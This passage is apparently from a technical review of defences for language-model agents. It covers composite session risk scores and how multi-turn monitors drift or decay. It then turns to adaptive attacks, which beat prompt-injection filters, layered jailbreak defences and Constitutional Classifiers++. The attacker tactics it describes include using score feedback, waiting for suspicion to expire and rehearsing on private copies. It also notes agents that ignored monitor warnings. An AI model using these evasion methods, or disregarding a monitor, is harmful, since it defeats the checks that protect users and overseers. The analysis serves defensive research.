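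The main performance measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 means the score tends to rank harmless conversations as riskier than attacks. AUROC describes the ranking over all thresholds, so it doesn't show the error rates at the threshold in use.

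The hand-weighted score had an overall AUROC of 0.598. With a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. It separated attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly when attackers split up a request or gradually wore down refusals, but its AUROC was only 0.159 when they collected personal information piece by piece. The harmless conversations in that group were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names than the attacks, so the accumulation signal was higher for them than for the attacks.

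Tuning the weights improved the result, but in effect it reduced the composite score to one signal. On a larger set with five kinds of attack, the original weights gave 0.523 and the best weights from a search gave 0.784. Those best weights were 0 for drift, 0.05 for accumulated information and 0.95 for compliance. The compliance signal is itself doubtful, because it detects refusals with a keyword list whose results matched those of the guard model Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 excerpts.

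### Learning from the sequence or reading the transcript

Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network to process the signals in order, along with features such as message length. It can learn, for example, that drift matters more when disclosures are also rising. They trained it on synthetic conversations and tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, each with three user messages.

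| Method | AUROC | Harmless chats flagged when catching 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-weighted score | 0.063 | 98.7% |
| Learned model | 0.919 | 16.2% |
| Learned model, trained to ignore the type of attack | 0.929 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters), reading the transcript | 0.695 | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion parameters), reading the transcript | 0.997 | 100% |

The hand-weighted score ranked these conversations almost exactly backwards. Tests on similar data suggest this happened because ordinary users change the subject more than patient attackers do.

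Qwen3Guard, a small guard model that reads the conversation, was the best at ranking attacks above harmless chats. Its AUROC of 0.997 is incompatible with flagging every harmless chat at 90% detection, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. Its ranking performance still suggests that a developer should try a good guard model on the whole transcript before designing a session score.

The learned model scored nearly as well, at 0.919, but at the threshold chosen on synthetic conversations it caught only 21% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. It also generalised poorly to unfamiliar attacks. When it was trained on two of the three original kinds of attack and tested on the third, its ranking was perfect in one case, slightly worse than chance in another and completely backwards in the last.

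The learned model has little if any speed advantage over Llama Guard 3 once the time to compute its signals is included. For an eight-turn conversation, the model itself runs in 0.2 milliseconds, but computing its signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn, while Llama Guard 3 processes the whole transcript in 84 milliseconds. By 128 turns, the signals take 1.7 seconds per turn because the program recalculates them over the growing conversation. The learned model does show which signals rose and when, which may help a person review the decision.

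Even a judge that reads every session can miss an attack spread across many of them. Azarafrooz compared a judge that read one session at a time with one that read a log of all of them. Both lost about half of their detection rate when a program rewrote individual sessions to remove suspicious wording, even though the log fitted easily in the model's context window. A version that kept only the 50 most informative fragments was less affected. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and used judges from only one model family.

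Scoring one user's full history can miss an attacker who uses several accounts. Brown and colleagues group similar requests from different accounts and add up the highest suspicion scores in each group. An LLM reads the related requests together only if the total is high enough or the latest request is suspicious by itself. The system caught attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

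### When harmless steps add up

Small false rejection rates add up over a long task, and a running score can have the same problem if harmless steps keep raising it. If ordinary steps add 0.02 on average and the threshold is 1, a legitimate session will trigger an alarm after about 50 steps.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, found that drift can also hide attacks. Their monitor measures how far each new piece of text moves a model's activations towards a pattern associated with unsafe behaviour, then adds up the movements. On a benchmark with one or two injected steps in an otherwise normal task, the ordinary steps lowered the total, so it often peaked before the attack. The monitor caught only 7% to 40% of the static attacks on six open models.

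The correction removed the average movement of harmless steps and the main ways those steps vary. It raised detection to between 60% and 85%, with no false alarms on that benchmark and a delay of 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. On another benchmark, where every turn advanced the attack, the corrected monitor caught all the attacks but raised false alarms on 12% of harmless tasks. A quarter of the attacks still succeeded because the monitor only warned the agent, and some models ignored the warning.

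Another remedy is to let suspicion expire. *ClawSentry* (2026) can drop high-risk events from its count after 300 seconds. Canale varied the half-life of suspicion in simulated network logs. Extending it from 1 hour to 24 raised false alarms from about 10 to 120 a day. With false alarms limited to ten a day, the share of attacks found fell from 56% to 33%. Canale recommends a separate detector for slow attacks. Without one, an attacker can wait for suspicion to expire, which is also the weakness of trust decay in stored memories, since both depend only on age.

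The right half-life also depends on how fast the agent works, because the same settings can produce a nearly constant alarm for a fast agent and none for a slow one. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 harmless debugging sessions through a monitor that adds 0.15 for each error, halves the total every 150 seconds and raises an alarm at 0.7. If the agent acts once a second, five errors in a row trigger the alarm. If it acts once a minute, the total cannot exceed 0.62, even if every action fails.

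Measuring decay in steps instead of seconds removes this dependence. Modgil tested a total that subtracts 0.10 at every action and never falls below zero. The results were identical at every speed, but the alarm still fired 26 times in a typical session. Another version fires only when the total crosses the threshold, and can't fire again until the total has fallen well below it. This reduced the repeats to at most three per session.

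### Recovering from a wrong early judgement

Scoring the whole session can turn one false alarm into many. Corll's session score never falls below the highest message risk. If one line in a novelist's request matches patterns worth 0.4 and 0.5, the session's risk stays at 0.9 or above, and the filter blocks every later message in that conversation. Mishra and colleagues also use the highest value reached, so later messages can't lower a session's final score.

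The Fujitsu trust agent could revise its assessment, but in the published prompt it is instructed to carry suspicious signals forward and respond more strictly if they recur, with no rule for withdrawing a suspicion. Later checkpoints may also read ambiguous steps as harmless if the first assessment describes an attack as routine maintenance. Singh and colleagues didn't test how the system recovers from mistaken suspicion or mistaken trust.

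Under the likelihood-ratio rule, evidence can lower the odds of an attack as well as raise them. If a false match multiplies the odds by 10 and each harmless step afterwards halves them, four harmless steps more than cancel the match. But an attacker can also add four harmless steps to cancel a correct match. Mishra and colleagues suggest requiring a sustained period of low risk before clearing a session, which slows this tactic but also prolongs every false alarm.

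A developer can avoid part of this tradeoff by storing each warning with its reason and how much it changed the score. If a person or a trusted record later confirms an innocent explanation, such as that the outside address belongs to the company's accountant, the layer can remove that warning's effect and recalculate the score. Harmless messages alone wouldn't clear the warning, but an innocent user wouldn't have to wait for it to expire.

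## How well do combined defences hold against adaptive attackers?

An agent with no defence can get a perfect score on a static test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried AgentDojo's standard injection on an unprotected agent running on GPT-5 Mini, and it never succeeded. A program that revised its injections after each failure succeeded against the same agent in 75% of scenarios. A developer who had installed a filter and run only the static test would have wrongly credited the filter with stopping every attack.

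Published attacks become less effective as developers train models and filters on them, and they tend to work best on the system they were written for. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) replayed attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen2.5-7B once each against Llama-3.1-8B behind the same defence, and only 7% worked. When an attacker had ten attempts to write new attacks for the Llama system, it succeeded on 12% to 31% of harmful requests, depending on the defence.

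### What a fair adaptive test has to state

A result against an adaptive attacker means little without a description of the attacker, starting with what the attacker knew. Nasr and colleagues attacked defences including MELON, which compares two runs of the agent's model. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, their attack program succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about MELON, and 95% of the time when it had full details of the paper and code.

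The test report should also state what feedback the attacker received, which can range from a bare "blocked" to the detector's exact score. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found weaknesses faster when they could see classifier scores. Seeing a composite trust score would help an attacker in the same way. If rewording an item raises its score from 0.40 to 0.45, the attacker knows the change helped even though the layer still blocks the item. A moderation layer therefore shouldn't return the score to the sender.

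An evaluation must also state the number of attempts, because even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success over a hundred independent attempts. The attacker's goal matters too, because getting one harmful answer is much easier than finding a method that works on many questions.

Finally, a comparison between defences should hold the false rejection rate fixed, since a strict threshold alone can make a detector look robust.

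Nasr and colleagues add that testing a defence with attacks cannot prove it robust. When a defence holds, the result is stronger evidence of robustness if more effort went into the attack. They don't consider a few days of computing on ordinary hardware a real obstacle for an attacker.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

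The table covers seven defences, all tested on AgentDojo with the same search program. The program made at most 800 attempts per scenario and, when attacking a filter, received the filter's score and verdict. PIGuard is a small classifier like ProtectAI-v2 and Prompt Guard, and Model Armor is Google's commercial filter. The first three columns of figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

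| Defence | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
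| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Static attacks had a 0% success rate against PIGuard and MELON with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most adaptive attacks succeeded against both. When the attack program succeeded against one of the seven defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed between 14 and 46 attempts. GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, but Nasr and colleagues expect that attacks with a larger budget would succeed against it too.

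PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Some of its resistance may come from blocking a lot. Nasr and colleagues say it's unclear whether any of the filters' small advantages would remain at a practical false positive rate.

The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a published success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. They also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which also relies on training. Data Sentinel hides a secret in a test prompt to check whether outside text has diverted the model. Its developers had reported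 almost no missed attacks, but the adaptive attack got past it every time.

People did even better than the program. More than 500 entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they could see how the agent responded to each attempt. The program beat 69% of the 29 combinations of model and defence that both it and people attacked, while at least one person beat each combination. The most successful participant who tried all 29 beat 75%.

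Most individual submissions failed, however. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked against MELON. The comparison is rough because contestants put different amounts of effort into different tasks. Such a drop would matter to an attacker who had only one try, but it gives little protection against hundreds of people who can keep trying.

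Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked "even when multiple guardrails are combined", which is the finding most relevant to composite scores. They also write that stacking detectors doesn't solve the underlying problem. They publish no success rates for several detectors at once, but they pair MetaSecAlign with each of the seven defences in the table. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign alone, 64% with PIGuard added, 82% with Model Armor and 84% with MELON. The other four defences made almost no difference. The three that helped also cut the share of tasks completed from 73% to between 38% and 60%. LLMail-Inject and the seven-safeguard stack provide better measurements of several checks used together. Combining defences halved the share of successful teams in LLMail-Inject, while six safeguards together barely beat the best single one in the seven-safeguard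 stack.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences such as CaMeL, which plan a task before the agent reads any outside text. Their attack would have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because the injected text could not change which actions the agent took. They note that such defences suit only some tasks. Their results are therefore evidence against defences that judge text or train a model to resist injected text, but not against every way of protecting an agent.

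### Ten attempts against a layered defence

Bayoumi and colleagues tested a combined defence directly in November 2026. It has two layers, neither of which requires any training:

1. Before the model answers, the defence marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder to stay safe.
2. After the model answers, the same model rereads the answer in a separate context, and the defence replaces the answer with a refusal if the model judges it harmful.

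The attacker was Mistral-7B, a small language model. It had up to ten attempts to get the defended model to comply with each of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. After each failure, it received the defended model's reply before trying again. It had no information about which defence was in place. The researchers also measured how many of 250 harmless prompts, written to resemble harmful ones, each system refused.

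| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B: static | Adaptive | False refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: static | Adaptive | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 74% | 10% | 22% | 48% | 8% |
| Safety reminder | 23% | 60% | 11% | 8% | 16% | 23% |
| Spotlighting | 20% | 57% | 12% | 7% | 31% | 14% |
| Both layers | 10% | 45% | 20% | 4% | 12% | 26% |

Combining the layers gave the lowest attack success rate on both models, although on Llama its advantage over the reminder alone could be due to chance. On Qwen, an attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 45% of the requests, more than four times the rate for static attacks.

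The rise came mainly from having more attempts. The attacker's first attempts succeeded about as often as the static prompts did. If each attempt against the layered Qwen system had an independent 9.7% chance of success, an attacker who learned nothing between attempts would still succeed at least once in ten tries 64% of the time. The measured 45% is lower, presumably because some requests are much harder than others.

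Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 requests to Qwen to find out how much the replies helped the attacker. This time, they told it only that each attempt had failed. Without a defence, it succeeded on 70 requests, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against both layers, it succeeded on 41, compared with 48. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a test of this size could miss a moderate effect. Making refusals less informative would therefore have done little to stop this attacker.

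The output check contributed most of the layered defence's advantage on static prompts. The first layer alone allowed 18% of the static attacks on Qwen, only slightly fewer than spotlighting. Adding the output check cut this to 10%. The reminder and spotlighting both depend on the model obeying an added instruction, and they often failed on the same requests. On Qwen, the adaptive attacker beat the reminder on 73% of the requests where it beat spotlighting. The output check depends instead on the model's ability to recognise its own harmful answers, which may explain why the same design held up better on Llama.

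Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the defence's advantage doesn't come from refusing more, because refusals of harmful prompts hardly changed in a matched test. But false refusals doubled on Qwen and more than tripled on Llama, so the comparison isn't at a fixed false rejection rate. The same problem affects their finding that spotlighting was twice as easy to beat as the reminder on Llama, because the reminder refused 23% of the harmless prompts and spotlighting refused 14%. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see fewer false refusals.

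A cascade can fail when its first stage clears harmful requests. In an earlier version of the defence, a classifier scored each request, and the system hardened only those that looked risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and applied both layers to every request.

The test's results are a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because the test used a small attacking model and stopped after ten attempts. The eight full adaptive runs took about 165 hours on a consumer graphics card, so a developer who can run the defended model can probably run a similar test.

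### GuardrailAgent, a more favourable result

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better figures for another defence that checks both inputs and outputs. The system compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreaking. A second agent then compares the answer with about 900 known harmful answers. When the output check catches an attack that the input check missed, the system can add the prompt to its collection of jailbreaks.

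GuardrailAgent, using GPT-4.1-mini as its checker, detected 93.9% of the jailbreak prompts sent to ChatGLM3-6B, a small model from 2023, and flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4, the best of the filters it was compared with, detected 72.0% of the jailbreak prompts and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. Chang and colleagues don't compare the two at the same false positive rate, so part of GuardrailAgent's lead could come from flagging prompts more readily.

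Both parts of the main test were fairly easy. The harmless prompts came from a chatbot asked for legal and harmless ones, and most were simple requests such as drafting an email to a professor. Some of the attacks adapted to the unprotected chat models, but none adapted to GuardrailAgent. GuardrailAgent's collections also contained papers or example prompts for most of the attack families in the test. It detected 100% of several attacks built on fixed templates, but only 70% to 77% of attacks from PAIR, a method in which a language model revises each prompt. Bayoumi and colleagues based their attacker on PAIR.

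The output check added little. Among prompts that had definitely produced a harmful answer from ChatGLM3-6B, the input check missed 13.7%. The output check caught only 15.9% of those missed prompts, so about 11.5% of all the harmful prompts got past both checks.

Chang and colleagues also tested two attackers they call adaptive. The first added one of five standard injections to each jailbreak to try to confuse the checking agent, and detection stayed between 86% and 93%. Nobody revised these injections in response to the results, so this was closer to a static attack.

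The second attacker was a program that reworded 1,440 prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, so that they would no longer resemble known jailbreaks. Of these, 232 got past the comparison with known jailbreaks, 48 got past the whole input check and 20 produced a harmful answer, a success rate of 1.4%. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time. An attacker who can choose between the old and new wording should never do worse than before, so the lower rate suggests that the attack was weak. The program tried to beat only the comparison with known jailbreaks, and it stopped rewording a prompt once it had passed, even if a later check caught it.

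GuardrailAgent's ability to learn from attacks is promising. Starting with empty collections, it reached 80% detection at the input after processing about 90 attacks. But the results don't show how it would perform against an attacker who adapts to the complete system. Its checks also take about 6.8 seconds for the input and 3.6 for the output, which is slow for an agent that needs many of them.

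### Constitutional Classifiers++

The strongest evidence that combined defences can hold comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. Its system guards a chat model against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", written rules about what is allowed.

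The system has two stages. A probe reads the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the prompt and answer together. The final risk score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

where each z is the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, as in logistic regression. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.2. Their values of z are about 2.2 and −1.4, so the combined value is about 0.58, a probability of 0.64.

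Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone on about 7,000 static exchanges from earlier attacks. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all were trained on similar data.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false rejection rate was at most about 0.05%.

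Anthropic measured robustness by paying outside testers to attack the system (red-teaming). The testers received sample questions with the grading criteria and could earn up to $35,000. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got answers to at least six of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table compares four versions of the defence, with the compute of the oldest version set to 100.

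| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version during an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and it took 30 hours to find. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. The reported 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the second version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

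The saving is well supported, but the improvement in robustness over the previous versions is less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is a rate of 0.005 per thousand, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the rates of all three earlier versions. The campaigns also used different guarded models, rewards and questions. Anthropic's announcement also describes an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published for the first system to 0.05%, but in the table the final version refused only about a third less often than the oldest version, and more often than the two intermediate ones.

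Stronger attackers may also succeed where paid testers fail. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic says the first generation cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, but HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public contest in which four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest had 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats.

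Later attacks have been more successful. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers, but does not mention the ++ version. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anthropic's own automated attacker, Anvil, found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons. In one of the human campaigns, testers spent 430 hours and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Hours of human testing are therefore becoming a less useful measure of how long a defence would hold.

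A classifier also screens only the traffic that reaches it. The ++ paper warns that software bugs can have the same effect as a jailbreak. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, August 2026) reported a gap in coverage that involved no attack.

### Why the results differ

The four tests measured different things, so their success rates can't be ranked against one another.

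| Defence tested | What the attacker had | Attempts | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single filters on AgentDojo | The filter's score and verdict | Up to 800 per scenario | One unauthorised action |
| Layered input and output defence | The model's replies | Up to 10 per request | One harmful answer |
| GuardrailAgent, rewording attack | The score from one of its checks | Up to 20 rounds per prompt | One harmful answer |
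| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Access to the guarded model, sample questions and grading criteria | 198,000 in total | One method that works on at least six of eight questions |

Part of the gap between Nasr and colleagues' results and Anthropic's comes from the differences shown in the last column. The contest organisers counted a defence as beaten if any participant succeeded once. By that standard, Constitutional Classifiers++ was beaten too, because testers found one high-risk vulnerability. It was still much harder to beat than the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, which their program usually beat in fewer than 100 attempts.

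Training data probably explains some of that difference. Small injection filters are trained mostly on known attacks and harmless prompts, so new wording can easily fall outside their training data. Anthropic's classifiers are trained to recognise a subject, and an attacker who wants detailed help with a weapon can't avoid the subject entirely. Disguising the subject can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Anthropic applied two such disguises to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The loss varied, so attackers may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

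An attacker trying to hijack an agent has more freedom, because actions such as sending an email or deleting a file are ordinary office work. Many of the injections that got past the filters on AgentDojo looked like routine business notes, which a classifier trained to detect weapons content would not flag. The results for Constitutional Classifiers++ therefore show that a composite score can work well for a narrow and distinctive class of harmful chat requests, but not that it would stop a confidently worded false memory or an injection that redirects a supplier's payment.

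Secrecy seems to help less than limiting the number of attempts. Hiding the replies barely slowed Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker, though it had only ten attempts in which to learn from them. An exact score is probably much more useful to an attacker with hundreds of attempts, as Anthropic found with the government testers. A developer loses little by keeping the score private, but should assume that attackers will learn how the defence works.

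Account bans directly limit how many attempts an attacker can make. UK AISI ran its attack on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that an ordinary account would probably have been closed after repeated flags. It recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a better classifier for single exchanges may not be enough. An Anthropic safeguards report lists offline monitoring, access controls and rapid response to new jailbreaks alongside its real-time classifiers.

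Bans are harder to apply to prompt injection. A malicious email reaches the agent through the victim's account, so closing that account would punish the wrong person. The shop could block the sender, but a new email address is easy to get. An attacker could also buy the same agent, practise on a private copy and send the victim only the version that worked. The shop's moderation layer would then process only one of the attacker's hundreds of attempts.
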